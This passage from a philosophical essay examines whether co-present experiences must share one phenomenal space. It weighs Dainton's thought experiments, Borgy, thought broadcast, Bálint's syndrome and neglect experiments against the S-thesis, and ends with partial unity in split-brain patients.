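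In a 2004 reply that Crutchfield quotes, Dainton objects that Revonsuo generalises from vision to the whole of consciousness. If Dainton walks around on a dry, sunny day while listening to a recording of heavy rain, he does not start to see rain, and the sunshine and the sound of rain do not alternate. If he crossed a hot desert wearing a virtual reality headset that showed an underwater scene, he would still feel hot, dry air on his skin. He concedes that the mountain and the sea might be superimposed in one space, but thinks this is no more likely than two separate spaces.

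Crutchfield answers that the senses do influence one another. In the McGurk effect, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching someone say "ga" usually hear "da". In the ventriloquism effect, a sound seems to come from something other than its real source. Dainton regards this second effect as too limited to matter, and Crutchfield complains that Dainton says little to support this. But both effects occur when a sight and a sound could plausibly come from the same event, such as a person speaking, so they give us less reason to expect that seeing a mountain would change how water feels.

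Dainton's examples make alternation seem unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against merging. The sound of recorded rain does not match a sunny street, but it still seems to be around the listener's head, and her head seems to be in the street. The headset example supports his case even less. If a fish appeared on the display, it would presumably seem to be in front of the same face that felt the dry air. Both examples seem to involve one space whose contents do not belong together, which is roughly what Revonsuo means by merging.

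When someone wearing a headset turns her head, the view changes to match, which helps to connect what she sees with the body she feels. In Dainton's case, nothing you did with your body in the sea would change your view of the mountain, and this difference might keep the mountain and the sea apart in your experience. We don't know whether the brain would keep placing your limbs below your eyes if your movements didn't affect what you saw.

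Crutchfield treats Dainton's concession as a weakness and calls the example "somewhat less than conclusive". But the S-thesis implies that co-present experiences always share a space, so one genuine exception would refute it, and Dainton does not have to show that two spaces are the most likely result. The concession weakens his argument only if we also doubt that his description is coherent, and Revonsuo's evidence about human eyes is irrelevant to that.

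### Seeming to be in two places

Meehan describes the last stage differently. You might seem to be on the mountain and hallucinating the water, or in the water and hallucinating the mountain. He points out that people can hallucinate without being fooled, as when someone hallucinates an elephant in the refrigerator and knows it is not there.

Dainton replied that you would have no reason to regard either set of experiences as a hallucination, because you would know about the experiment and so know that your eyes and skin were both giving you accurate information about where they were. This is true, but it concerns what you would believe rather than what you would experience. As Crutchfield notes, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. You could likewise know that your body was in the sea while it felt as if it were on the mountain.

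Meehan also argues that your sight and your bodily sensations would remain coordinated. If someone asked you to point at the bird, you would move your arm as if the bird were in front of you, even though your finger felt wet and was really pointing at the seabed. He concludes that the bird and your finger would be in a single phenomenal space. Dainton anticipated this objection and replied that the coordination would show only that they shared an *imagined* space. Meehan answers that an imagined space could differ from the actual phenomenal space only by representing the world inaccurately, and that phenomenal space is often inaccurate too, as illusions show.

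Dainton can instead distinguish between perceiving and pretending. It might simply look to you as if the bird were beyond your fingertip, or you might work out how to move by pretending that your arm was attached below your eyes. This distinction does not depend on how accurately you point. Coordination is also possible without a single experienced space. A drone pilot can push a lever to the left to make a distant aircraft turn left without feeling that the aircraft is in the room with her. Crutchfield is therefore right that we could not tell from your pointing whether you experienced one space.

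Meehan's most useful point is that people locate themselves both relative to what they currently perceive and relative to things they don't. Someone in a library can see that she is to the left of a bookcase, and she may also have a sense of where she is relative to the exit, which is out of sight. Perception is not enough for the second kind of location, because two places can look exactly alike. A visitor to a film set of Times Square might correctly judge that she is beside a subway entrance but wrongly think she is in New York. In Dainton's case, you might seem to be both in the sea and on a mountain because of what you knew about the scientists' plans. That impression of being in two geographical locations would not show that you experienced two spaces.

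This is a good objection to an argument that starts from the impression of being in two places. Dainton replied that his argument starts from the claim that your bodily experiences are spatially isolated from what you see and hear, and he treats the impression as a consequence. He also distinguished three things that "where are you?" might mean: where your thinking seems to occur, where you perceive the world from, and where your brain is. These are usually the same place, but they can differ.

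Dainton's reply removes the faulty inference but leaves no support for the claim that the two sets of experiences are isolated. Crutchfield points out that Meehan disputes this very claim. Dainton can ask us to imagine the case and agree with him, but Revonsuo and Meehan have imagined it and disagree.

### The numb arm

Crutchfield tries to avoid this stalemate with a case he calls the "Big-Numb-Arm". In this case, one of your arms is extremely long and flexible. You have no feeling in it and no sense of its position, but you can still feel things with the hand at the end. You look at some objects on a table while this hand, wherever it is, holds a cup. You cannot point with that hand to anything you see. Crutchfield thinks that your sight of the table and your feeling of the cup would be co-present, but that the cup would not appear to be in the same space as the table.

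This case has some advantages over Dainton's. All your other experiences are spatially integrated, so we only need to imagine that the experiences in one hand are spatially cut off from the rest. Meehan also cannot argue that you would point in the right direction, since you would not know how to. Suppose you recognised the object in the hand as a paperweight that you keep in your office. Crutchfield thinks you would then know where the hand was, but the paperweight would still not seem to be in any direction from you. This is plausible because knowing a fact need not change how things seem, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal when you know they are equal.

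However, the cup could still seem to have some spatial relation to the table. If your arm were half a mile long, the cup might seem to be somewhere within half a mile, in no particular direction. Crutchfield rejects this reply because he thinks it would make the S-thesis nearly vacuous. But Dainton's statement of the S-thesis doesn't specify how precise the spatial connections have to be. To decide whether such a vague relation is enough, we need to know when a spatial relation is missing from an experience and when it is only indistinct.

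### Borgy and his ducks

The same question arises for Borgy, an imaginary subject described by Bayne. Borgy has three bodies, each with its own brain, and miniature radio transmitters connect the brains about as closely as the two halves of a human brain are connected. He controls all three bodies directly. At a single moment, he might feel the sun in Sydney, hear a plane over the Sonoran desert and smell croissants in Paris. If there is a duck in front of each body, Bayne thinks Borgy might experience one duck as bigger than the others without experiencing any duck as lying in a particular direction from another.

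Each of Borgy's bodies perceives its own surroundings in the normal way, without the separation of sight, hearing and touch that you undergo in Dainton's case. Borgy's case therefore avoids the worry that seeing something might always involve feeling one's own body in the same space. Bayne uses Borgy to argue that a unified consciousness does not have to be organised around one body. Chomanski reports that Roelofs and Watzl further conclude that it does not need one space.

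Chomanski accepts that Borgy's experiences are co-present but denies that they present separate spaces. He first argues that having separate bodies is not enough for separate spaces. Someone who lost all feeling in their torso would no longer feel that their head, hands and feet were connected, but would still experience them in one space. He also argues that Borgy can experience one space without a single point of view from which everything has a direction. Someone can hear two people talking in the next room as next to each other without hearing either as on the left.

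He uses the same example to explain how a spatial relation can be indistinct without being missing. The listener hears the two voices as having *some* left-to-right order, but does not hear which order it is. If she looked into the room, she would find out. Chomanski calls things that are experienced in this way "determinably" related. Even a very faint flicker and a very faint sound, neither of which has any definite place, would on his view seem to be related in this minimal way. His argument about Borgy then runs roughly as follows:

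1. Borgy experiences the duck in Sydney as being somewhere in space.
2. He experiences the duck in Paris as being somewhere in space.
3. To experience something as being in space is at least to experience it as having some spatial relation or other to whatever else one is experiencing as being in space.
4. If Borgy's experiences of the two ducks are co-present, each duck is among the things to which he experiences the other as related.
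5. So if the experiences are co-present, he experiences the two ducks as being in one space.

On this argument, Borgy's experiences either have a minimal spatial connection or are not co-present at all. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which seems too strong. Experiencing a duck as being in space may involve experiencing it as related to some other things, such as a pond, but it doesn't follow that it involves experiencing the duck as related to everything else that appears to be in space. Similarly, if you see someone as a member of a football team, you see her as having team-mates, but you need not see every other player in view as one of them. Borgy's duck in Sydney already has spatial relations to the things around it. Chomanski would have to explain why it must also seem related to the duck in Paris.

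His example of the voices does not help him here, because the listener hears both voices as coming from the next room. If she wants to hear or see their order more clearly, she knows how, but Borgy could not make the relation between the ducks clearer by turning any of his heads. He could fly one of his bodies to Paris, but then he would be having different experiences. So it is hard to say how an extremely indistinct relation differs from no relation.

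In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Dainton notes that two sounds can be clearly co-present even when their distance and direction are very unclear. He asks why, if there could be beings whose experience had only weak spatial connections, there could not also be beings whose experience had several separate spatial fields. Chomanski replies that making a relation less and less definite eventually produces a completely indefinite relation, not two unrelated spaces. This is a fair reply to an argument from gradual change, but it does not show that separate spaces are impossible, since a creature might have them without having started from one space.

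Chomanski also considers the worry that his minimal relation is too thin to be interesting, and answers that it can still explain behaviour. For example, an animal that hears a threatening sound without hearing where it comes from may look around in fear, because it hears the sound as being *somewhere* in the space around it. This suggests a test that he does not discuss. Suppose one of Borgy's bodies picked up a faint, threatening sound without hearing where it came from. If all three bodies looked around, he might have heard the sound as being somewhere in a single space. If only one did, the sound presumably seemed to be somewhere near that body, which would be some evidence for separate spaces.

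Even if step 3 is true, co-present experiences need only share a perspective in a very weak sense. Chomanski's single space need not have a common centre, and things in it need not appear at any distance or in any direction from one another. Borgy would have one space in this sense but three points of view. If we instead mean a space with a single centre, like the one in which most people perceive their surroundings, Borgy is a good counterexample, provided such a subject is possible.

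### One creature or several subjects?

Revonsuo's fallback, that a non-human creature with spatially unconnected experiences would house more than one subject, would make Borgy three subjects with one space each. (This would help only if experiences that belong to different subjects cannot be co-present.)

This makes the S-thesis's necessity claim true by definition unless Revonsuo can count subjects without mentioning space. But the obvious ways to do this favour Bayne, since Borgy has a single system for thought and action. Revonsuo could reply that having a single system shows only that Borgy can combine information from all three bodies, as people do with things they have not experienced together.

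The comparison between the ducks is harder for Revonsuo to explain. If Borgy *experiences* the duck in Sydney as bigger than the duck in Paris, he has the two experiences together, because a felt contrast requires co-presence. Revonsuo would have to say that Borgy only *judges* that it is bigger, as someone might judge that today's duck is bigger than yesterday's. The fallback would then imply that a creature with unconnected spaces could compare things in different spaces but could never feel a contrast between them. That might be true, but Revonsuo gives no argument for it, and it would be very difficult to check from outside.

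His conjecture that a spatially organised field in the brain produces unity could also give content to the fallback. If scientists confirmed the conjecture in humans and then found three separate fields in Borgy, they would have an independent reason to think that he was three subjects. The reason would not be conclusive, since a different sort of brain might produce unity differently.

The fallback seems much less natural in Dainton's case. If, contrary to Revonsuo's prediction, you did experience the mountain and the sea as unconnected, he would have to say that the scientists created a second subject by switching on the artificial head. Yet you might later remember seeing the bird while you felt the water, and say so in one sentence. Your memory could be wrong, but we would want evidence of this beyond the fact that the bird and the water did not appear in one space.

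### Out-of-body experiences and doubles

Nobody has carried out Dainton's experiment, but some people report seeming to be in two places. Revonsuo discusses out-of-body experiences. In the cases he knows of, the person sees the world from a point outside her body, and her body appears as one object among others. Sometimes this viewpoint alternates with the normal one, occasionally very quickly, but he says the person sees the world from only one of them at any one time. He concludes that these cases do not seriously threaten the spatial unity of consciousness.

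He relies on the cases he knows, not on a systematic survey, so we should not put much weight on the claim that nobody ever has both viewpoints at once. But his conclusion does not depend on that claim. A woman who seems to be near the ceiling and sees her body on the bed below experiences the ceiling and the bed as parts of one room. Even if she felt that she was in both places at once, they would be two places in one space, and Dainton needs two spaces.

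The same is true of heautoscopy, a condition in which a patient sees a double of herself and may feel located in both bodies. If she felt that she was at both ends of a room, her report could count against the idea that every perspective has exactly one centre. But it would not show that her experiences lacked a common space, because the double would still have a distance and a direction from her. We would also need to know whether she felt located in both bodies at once or in each in quick succession, since someone who switched rapidly between them might later describe this as having been in two places at once. An experiment that gave healthy people a sense of having two bodies would raise the same questions, even if most participants agreed on a questionnaire that they had felt present in both.

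Experiments on the rubber-hand illusion offer some indirect evidence about merging. People watch someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in the same way, and they feel the touch in the rubber hand. Chomanski cites Armel and Ramachandran (2003) and Lloyd (2007), whose work suggests that the illusion weakens as the rubber hand moves further away. But people can still feel it when the hand is at an anatomically impossible distance, and in the right conditions they can even feel touch in a table. Although their bodies could not be in these places, the places are still part of the scene in front of them. This fits Revonsuo's prediction that the brain would merge the mountain and the sea. However, people in these experiments can see where they feel the touch, whereas in Dainton's case you could not see the water.

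A closer test, without brain surgery, would be to have a volunteer lie in a tank of water and wear a headset showing the view from a camera on a distant mountain. If she said her legs seemed to be below the camera, that would support Revonsuo. If she said the mountain did not seem to be in any direction from her legs, Dainton would have better evidence than he has now, but Chomanski could still say the mountain seemed to be *somewhere* in relation to them. It is not clear that she could tell the difference.

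## Experiences without a place, and located states that are not conscious

In Dainton's case, the mountain and the sea each seem to be somewhere. Thoughts, moods and some smells may not seem to be anywhere, yet people have them while looking at a street or listening to a song. If these experiences are co-present and one of them has no apparent place, then co-presence does not require a shared space, as the S-thesis claims it does. Meehan thinks the S-thesis is also wrong because states can share a space without being experienced together.

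### Hume's passions and Strawson's sounds

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume claimed that something can exist and yet be nowhere. A moral reflection, he wrote, cannot be to the left or right of a passion, and a smell or a sound cannot be square or round. He thought this was true of everything we perceive except what we see and touch. If a fig is at one end of a table and an olive is at the other, we suppose the sweet taste is in the fig and the bitter taste in the olive. Hume thought the mind adds these locations because each taste regularly accompanies a particular fruit.

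A hum can seem to come from the left without seeming to have any shape, so his point about shape does not settle the question of place. In the second chapter of *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson made the more direct claim that sounds differ in pitch, loudness and timbre but are not spatial in themselves. He thought we hear them as coming from a direction only because we also see and touch things. He then imagined a being who could only hear, and gave it something like places by adding a "master-sound" that never stops but changes in pitch. The being might hear a certain tune only when the master-sound was near a certain pitch, much as a walker hears a street musician only when she is near his corner.

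If this being is possible, it hears the tune and the master-sound together without experiencing either in a space. A defender of the S-thesis could reply that the range of pitches is the being's space. But the tune has a "place" in that range only because the being hears it together with the master-sound at a certain pitch. This space therefore depends on co-presence and cannot explain it.

Strawson was probably wrong about human hearing. Chomanski cites the philosopher James Van Cleve, who hears a mockingbird's notes as having an "over thereness" of their own. He also cites Casey O'Callaghan, who points out that people can hardly help turning towards a sound behind them, and don't have to work out where it came from. But this evidence doesn't show that every possible being would hear sounds as having a place, and the S-thesis is supposed to say what co-presence is for any being that has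 it.

Smells are less clear. Someone who notices a faint smell of gas in her kitchen may have no idea which direction it comes from. Chomanski would say that it still seems to be "out there" or "in here", and it does seem natural to say she smells it in the air around her. But she also feels herself breathing in, and perhaps only this feeling has a place. Hume could then say of the smell, as he did of the fig's taste, that we give it a place only because it accompanies something that has one.

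### Are thoughts in the head?

Chomanski replies to Hume that thoughts have an apparent place, although a very imprecise one. He compares it to the properties that mathematicians study in topology. If we draw a triangle on a rubber sheet and stretch it, the triangle may turn into a circle, but a dot inside it will stay inside. Similarly, a thought can seem to be inside the head without seeming closer to one ear than the other. The person also experiences her head as being in the same space as the street, so the thought and the street would share a space.

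Many philosophers, including Dainton, Bayne and Chalmers, find by introspection that at least some of their thoughts have no apparent place. Chomanski finds that his own thoughts seem to be in his head, especially when he thinks in silent speech. He doesn't think introspection can settle the matter, so he offers two other arguments.

According to several leading theories, conscious thinking always involves sensory experience, such as silently "hearing" words or picturing something. If all sensory experience is at least minimally spatial, then so is all conscious thinking. Some philosophers reject these theories because they believe that people can have conscious thoughts without words or images. Chomanski replies that even a thought of this kind might seem to be inside the thinker, but that possibility is no reason to believe that it does seem to be there.

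His second argument concerns thought broadcast, a symptom of schizophrenia in which patients feel that their thoughts escape from them. One 21-year-old student said that his thoughts left his head "on a type of mental ticker-tape". Chomanski points out that such patients still know their thoughts directly and regard them as their own, and that some do not believe that anyone else receives them. He concludes that the main change is in where the thoughts seem to be. Patients say that their thoughts have left and do not remark that their thoughts have a location for the first time, so the thoughts presumably seemed to be inside them before.

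This is some evidence that thoughts can have an apparent place, but it is weaker than it looks. The student also said that anyone nearby could know his thoughts, so the ticker-tape may have been his explanation of how they had stopped being private. Chomanski accepts that this kind of explanation is plausible when patients believe that others have access to their thoughts, and he relies on cases where they don't. But for those cases he mainly quotes clinicians' definitions, and the word "escape" in a definition may not capture what a patient feels. We also use such words without meaning them spatially, as when someone says that a name has escaped her.

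Another objection is that people may say their thoughts are in their heads only because they believe the brain does the thinking. Aristotle and the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who gave this role to the heart, would probably have described their thoughts differently. Chomanski replies that his opponents may equally say their thoughts are nowhere because they have absorbed a theory on which minds are unlike physical things. He also quotes Dennett's story "Where Am I?", in which the narrator looks at his own brain in a vat and finds that his thoughts seem to occur where he is standing. The story is fiction, so it doesn't show that people would react like this, but if they would, they do not simply infer the place of their thoughts from the place of their brains.

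Chomanski claims only that we should assume all conscious thoughts have an apparent place until we have a good reason not to. This is too weak to establish that co-presence requires a shared space, because a single unlocated thought would be a counterexample. Suppose a woman is watching a film and suddenly realises, without words or images, that she has left the oven on. It is hard to say where this realisation seems to be, and I doubt she could say either.

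### Moods as changes in other experiences

Moods seem to be about nothing in particular, and they affect almost everything else in a person's mind. Chomanski explains this by treating a mood as a pattern of changes in other experiences. On this view, when a man is gloomy, the street looks drab to him, his lunch tastes dull and his plans seem hopeless, but he has no further experience of gloom. This also explains why he may not notice his mood until a friend mentions it, since some patterns are hard to spot.

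On this account, asking whether the gloom is in the same space as the street makes no more sense than asking whether the slowness of a walk is next to the walk. Chomanski distinguishes the unity between two experiences from the unity between an experience and the way it presents things. He thinks only the first requires a shared space.

The philosopher Amy Kind has described cases in which a person's mood and the way the world looks to her seem to vary independently. For example, someone might say that the world looks no blacker today but that she is sinking deeper into depression. Chomanski suggests that she may be having sad thoughts more often. This may well be true of many people who would say this. But if she felt worse without any change in what she perceived, thought or felt in her body, her depression would seem to be a separate experience, and Chomanski would have to say where it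 is located.

His distinction also raises a problem for his account. If the gloom and the look of the street can go together without a shared space, then space does not explain everything that people experience together. Someone who thinks, like Tye, that a person has only one experience at a time could say that all of its aspects go together the way the gloom and the look of the street do. Chomanski can reply that a sight and a sound could each occur without the other, whereas gloom needs something to affect. That seems right for most moods, though we cannot rule out someone waking up with a feeling of dread before perceiving or thinking about anything.

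### Experience with no spatial structure

Experienced meditators sometimes describe an even emptier state of "pure awareness", without sights, sounds, thoughts or any sense of being somewhere. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has collected many such reports. Some people woken from sleep also say they were aware but not dreaming.

Such reports come after the experience, when the person is again aware of her body and the room around her. She may have forgotten a faint sense of space or not noticed it at the time. If she meditates in a tradition that teaches that awareness has no location, she may describe her experience in that tradition's terms. Someone who remembers nothing spatial about a period of sleep may have had a non-spatial experience, an experience that she has mostly forgotten, or no experience at all. Brain recordings could help show whether she was conscious, but we would need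 to know much more about the brain to tell from them whether her experience was spatial.

If some of these reports are accurate, they would refute the claim that every experience is spatial or depends on spatial experiences, which is a premise of Chomanski's argument. They would also count against Revonsuo's suggestion that information must have some spatial representation to become conscious. But they would not necessarily refute the S-thesis, which is about when *two* experiences are co-present. If pure awareness has only one element, it has nothing to be co-present with, so the S-thesis does not apply to it.

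A better counterexample would be a non-spatial experience with at least two elements. A meditator might say that she felt both calm and alert. Chomanski could answer that calmness and alertness are ways of being aware, not separate experiences. That answer would be harder to give if, in the same state, she also had a thought or heard a sound that seemed to have no location.

### Seeing a letter without seeing where it is

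A patient known as R.M. may have had non-spatial experiences of much more ordinary things, such as letters and short words. Two strokes had severely damaged his posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and left him with Bálint's syndrome. He could recognise letters and short words but often could not tell where they were, and said, "I can't see where it is."

In *Does Visual Spatial Awareness Require the Visual Awareness of Space?*, Schwenkler uses R.M.'s case to challenge the idea, which goes back to Kant, that nobody can see things as having shapes or positions without being aware of a single space that contains them. Defenders of this idea often argue that we cannot imagine an exception. Schwenkler thinks R.M. was one, and saw shapes "that did not appear to be in space at all".

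He relies on tests that Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman published in 1995. In one, a target appeared at one of five positions along a vertical or horizontal line. R.M. had to say whether it was up, down or in the centre, or whether it was left, right or in the centre, and he was correct 70% of the time. In another, he saw an X and an O and had to say where the X was in relation to the O. He was correct about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

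The first score is poor for such an easy task, but well above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. So R.M.'s brain had some information about where the target was. This does not show that he experienced the target as being there, since people can use visual information without being aware of it.

Chomanski's *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space* suggests that R.M. saw objects as being somewhere but in no definite place, much like the two voices in the next room. That would be enough to explain why he said he could not see where the objects were. R.M. also had trouble telling which way up objects were, but people with healthy vision can have trouble judging orientation away from where they are looking. In one experiment, they could not reliably judge a stimulus's orientation when it was only 8 degrees away, though in another they could recognise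 an animal in a picture more than 50 degrees away. We would not conclude that things at the edge of their vision do not seem to be in space.

Later tests support Chomanski to some extent. When a light appeared at one of twelve locations, R.M. reached for it more accurately than chance. Chomanski warns against relying on this result, because the brain systems that guide movement are partly separate from those responsible for conscious vision. But R.M. was also often right when he only had to name the location, and most of his mistakes were about the light's distance, not its direction. These tests took place several years after the ones Schwenkler relies on, though, so R.M. may have recovered some lost spatial experience. Chomanski prefers to think that R.M.'s spatial experience gradually became more definite, which is a simpler explanation but not the only possible one.

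Researchers also reported in 1997 that R.M. complained of stationary letters drifting about on the screen. Chomanski argues that R.M. could not have seen a letter move without seeing it change position relative to something. This is not quite true of all apparent motion, since people who have just watched a waterfall may see the rocks beside it as moving without seeming to change place. But a letter that drifts about on the screen does seem to change place. In *Balint's Syndrome, Visual Motion Perception, and Awareness of Space* (2018), Chomanski argues that two recent interpretations of the case have trouble explaining this apparent motion, and again concludes that R.M. kept some awareness of the space around objects. French (2018), in *Bálint's syndrome, object seeing, and spatial perception*, also doubts that the evidence shows that people with the syndrome see objects without seeing space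 or location.

Even if Schwenkler is right, R.M.'s vision alone does not show that experiences can be co-present without a shared space. R.M. may have seen objects one at a time, in which case he did not have two unlocated sights together. The best candidate for a counterexample is a letter that he saw while he heard the experimenter's voice or felt the chair under him. It seems very likely that he had such experiences together, although the tests did not examine this. If the letter did not appear to be in space at all, his case would refute the claim that co-presence requires a shared space. At present, it seems more likely that the letter appeared in a very indefinite place, and it is unclear whether such a place is enough for the S-thesis.

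### The squares that patients did not report

Meehan's argument that a shared space is not *sufficient* for co-presence relies on patients with neglect. After damage to one side of the brain, these patients often fail to notice things on the opposite side, usually the left. In *Ventriloquism in patients with unilateral visual neglect*, Bertelson, Pavani and colleagues (2000) asked whether a square that such patients do not notice can still affect where they hear a sound coming from.

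Each patient sat in front of a monitor with a hidden loudspeaker on each side. In the main trials, both loudspeakers played the same tone for 120 milliseconds, so it seemed to come from the centre. At the same moment, a digit appeared in the middle of the screen, with a white square to its left, to its right, on both sides or on neither. The patient pointed to where the tone seemed to come from, using a hand they could not see, and then reported the digit and any squares.

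The researchers analysed five patients. When there was a square only on the left, the patients reported it on just 14 of 105 trials, and the researchers excluded those 14. On the remaining trials, all five patients pointed further to the left on average than they did when there was no square. The published statistics imply that the average shift was about 1.5 degrees, compared with about 5.6 degrees towards a square on either side in people without brain damage. The effect was small but statistically significant. (The researchers left out a sixth patient, who seemed to point at the right-hand squares instead of the tone, but including him would not have changed which results were significant.)

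The patients may have seen the squares and forgotten them while pointing. Bertelson and colleagues reply that patients reported the left square only slightly more often in an earlier task without pointing, but the rate in that task was 26% (15 of 58 trials), compared with 13% in the main task. Some forgetting is therefore possible, but it probably does not explain the whole effect. If patients had forgotten the square on 13% of all trials, these would make up about 15% of the trials on which they did not report it. An average shift of 1.5 degrees would then require a shift of about 10 degrees on those trials, which is slightly further than the square itself.

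Meehan uses the experiment to argue as follows:

1. The patients saw the left squares, but not consciously.
2. The squares affected where they located the tone.
3. So their visual sensation of the square and their auditory sensation of the tone were in one phenomenal space.
4. The two sensations were not experienced together, because only the auditory one was conscious.
5. So being in one phenomenal space is not enough for two states to be experienced together.

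When Meehan says that the two sensations are "co-present" in the space, he means only that both are located in it. He uses Dainton's term "co-conscious" for experiences that someone has together.

### From influence to a shared space

The first step of Meehan's argument is open to doubt. In trial runs, the patients generally noticed the left square when there was no digit to report, so their failure to report it depended partly on what else they had to do. If they had a faint experience of the square but could not report it, that experience might have been co-present with the tone. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it measured the patients' awareness of the square by their reports.

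The third step is also doubtful, because one state can affect the apparent place of another without having a place in the same space. A newspaper editor might lower her estimate of a crowd's size after reading a rival paper's estimate, without printing the rival's figure. Similarly, the brain might use information about the square to locate the tone, but place only the tone in the space that the patient experiences. According to the review *Dual Representation of the Auditory Space*, the brain has one representation of auditory space that people use explicitly and another they use implicitly. If so, we cannot assume that everything affecting where people hear a sound is in a single space.

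The effect also seems to depend on which part of the brain is damaged. *Audio-visual stimulation for visual compensatory functions in stroke survivors* reports that lights in the blind half of the visual field did not shift the apparent location of sounds in people blinded there by damage to the visual cortex. This suggests that the visual cortex has to process a light before the light can affect hearing. It does not show whether the result of this processing shares a space with the sound.

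Meehan can defend the third step with his own notion of phenomenal space, on which even an unconscious state can have a mental location. The shift in pointing is reasonable evidence that the state caused by the square had a mental location. But the S-thesis, as Dainton states it, concerns simultaneous *experiences*. An unconscious sensation is not an experience, so it cannot show that two experiences can share a space without being co-present.

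The experiment is more of a problem for the claim that the space *explains* co-presence. Suppose a patient's sensation of the square had a mental location all along, and she then became conscious of it while the tone was playing. The square and the tone would now be co-present, though neither had changed spaces. A defender of the S-thesis could say that two states are co-present because they are both conscious and share a space. But Bayne and Chalmers could say that whatever made the square conscious also made it part of her total experience. If so, the shared space might add nothing to the explanation.

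### A space for an inner sense

Meehan considers a version of the S-thesis that avoids the problem of the squares. Some philosophers think that a mental state is conscious because the person detects it with a kind of inner sense. On this view, the person might have a higher-order sensation, which is a sensation of one of her own mental states, for each conscious state. The modified S-thesis holds that two states are co-present if and because such sensations represent them as in the same mental space. The patients did not have higher-order sensations of the squares, so this version correctly implies that the squares and the tone were not co-present.

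Dainton objects that, on higher-order sensation theories, a person would be conscious only of the higher-order sensation and not of the state it detects. Meehan answers that the higher-order sensation need not itself be conscious. An unconscious sensation of a square can make a person aware of the square, and an unconscious higher-order sensation could similarly make her aware of her own sensation.

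He still rejects the modified thesis, for two reasons. The first is that he claims sight and hearing have separate mental spaces, so he thinks there is no single set of mental locations for the inner sense to detect. That doesn't seem to follow, since the inner sense might detect the result of calibrating the two spaces.

His second reason is better. While looking at a square, someone can think that the law aims at justice. This thought is not about anything spatial, and Meehan sees no reason to give it a location in a space whose purpose is to help people perceive where things are. It is also hard to see why the inner sense would mistakenly represent thoughts as having a location if they never have one. Meehan models the inner sense on ordinary perception, in which mistakes usually involve properties that the kind of thing perceived can have, such as when someone sees an orange car as red.

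Chomanski's claim that thoughts seem to be in the head would not by itself remove this difficulty, because a thought might seem to be in someone's head even if it had no location in the mental space Meehan describes. The modified thesis would also need an account of how many higher-order sensations are involved. If one sensation represents the square and another the tone, each could give its object a place in the same space without making anyone aware of the two together, as with the two brains of Crutchfield's creature. If a single sensation represents both, that seems to explain why the person experiences them together, whether or not the sensation also gives them a place.

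## Can two experiences share a third without sharing a perspective?

Suppose Ann has an ache in her foot while she watches a street and listens to a song. The ache is co-present with what she sees and with what she hears. We would normally assume that what she sees is also co-present with what she hears, but the definition of co-presence doesn't guarantee this. If the two were not co-present, no single perspective of Ann's would take in the street, the ache and the song.

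### Separate groups and overlapping groups

Co-presence is symmetric, so if Ann's ache is co-present with her sight of the street, the sight is also co-present with the ache. It is harder to say whether co-presence is transitive. Dainton compares it with being the same age, as Shores (2013) explains in *Ch.4 of Dainton’s Stream of Consciousness*. That relation is both symmetric and transitive, so sorting a crowd by age puts everyone in exactly one group. If co-presence is transitive too, every experience at a given moment belongs to exactly one group, or perspective, and is co-present with everything in that group and nothing outside it.

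Living next door is symmetric but not transitive. In a row of three houses, the family in the middle lives next door to both of the others, who do not live next door to each other. If co-presence worked like this, Ann's ache could belong to two perspectives at once, one that included the street and one that included the song. Dainton calls a consciousness with this structure "partially or weakly unified".

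More generally, suppose that *a* is co-present with *b*, and *b* with *c*, but *a* is not co-present with *c*. The largest groups whose members are all co-present with one another are then {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}, which share *b*. A chain of five experiences, each co-present only with its neighbours, would produce four such groups. Each group would overlap the next, but the first and last would have no member in common.

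Some accounts of co-presence seem to rule this out. If experiences are co-present because they lie in one phenomenal space, co-presence is transitive, provided that no experience can lie in two spaces. If a single act of awareness unites them, co-presence is transitive provided that no experience can fall under two acts of awareness, which Dainton calls the "confinement thesis". But if experiences are co-present because they are parts of a larger experience, co-presence need not be transitive, since one thing can be part of two wholes, as a wall can be part of two semi-detached houses. Ann's ache could likewise be part of two larger experiences, so Bayne needs his unity thesis as well as his account of co-presence to exclude partial unity.

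On Masrour's account, by contrast, a chain from the street to the ache and another from the ache to the song together make a chain from the street to the song. So the street and the song would be unified even if there were nothing it was like for Ann to have both together. This is another reason to think his chains explain why experiences belong to one stream, not why they are co-present.

### Three pairs without a trio

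Even if co-presence is transitive, it might not give Ann a single perspective. If three offices are connected only by a separate telephone line between each pair, all three pairs can talk at the same time, but the three offices can't all talk on one line. Similarly, there might be something it is like for Ann to have any two of her three experiences together, but nothing it is like for her to have all three together. Every pair would still be co-present, so transitivity would hold.

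Dainton defines his largest groups in terms of pairs, so he would have to count the three experiences as one group. Bayne and Chalmers avoid the problem by stating the unity thesis for any *set* of experiences a subject has at one time. If the thesis is true, Ann's three experiences are all unified together, not only in pairs.

Dainton could reply that the street and the ache together form an experience, which is co-present with the song. That would make all three jointly co-present, but this further co-presence doesn't follow from the facts about which pairs are co-present. His simplest solution is probably to say that co-presence can hold among any number of experiences at once. This makes the basic relation slightly more complicated, but a relation-first account needs it if it builds perspectives from co-presence alone.

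### One fear or two

The best-known candidates for partial unity are people with a "split brain". To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes perform a callosotomy, in which they cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres. The right hemisphere is the first to receive what a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at, and it also controls her left hand. The left hemisphere is the first to receive what she sees to the right, and it controls her right hand and usually her speech.

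In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter shows a patient the word TAXABLE so that TAX appears on the left and ABLE on the right. When the experimenter asks what the word is, the patient says "ABLE". When he asks her to write it with her left hand, she typically writes "TAX". Now suppose that she is also afraid, and that her fear is available along with either word. Call her experience of TAX E1, her experience of ABLE E2 and her fear E3. If E1 and E2 both occur but are not co-present, there are two ways to describe her:

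- **One shared fear.** E3 is co-present with E1 and with E2. Co-presence is not transitive, and she has two perspectives that overlap in the fear.
- **Two duplicate fears.** She has two fears that feel exactly alike. One is co-present with E1, the other is co-present with E2, and nothing links the two pairs. Co-presence can still be transitive.

She could not tell by introspection which description was correct, because in either case each perspective would include one word and one fear. Bayne rejects the duplicates because, on his way of counting experiences, a subject cannot have two experiences with the same character at the same time.

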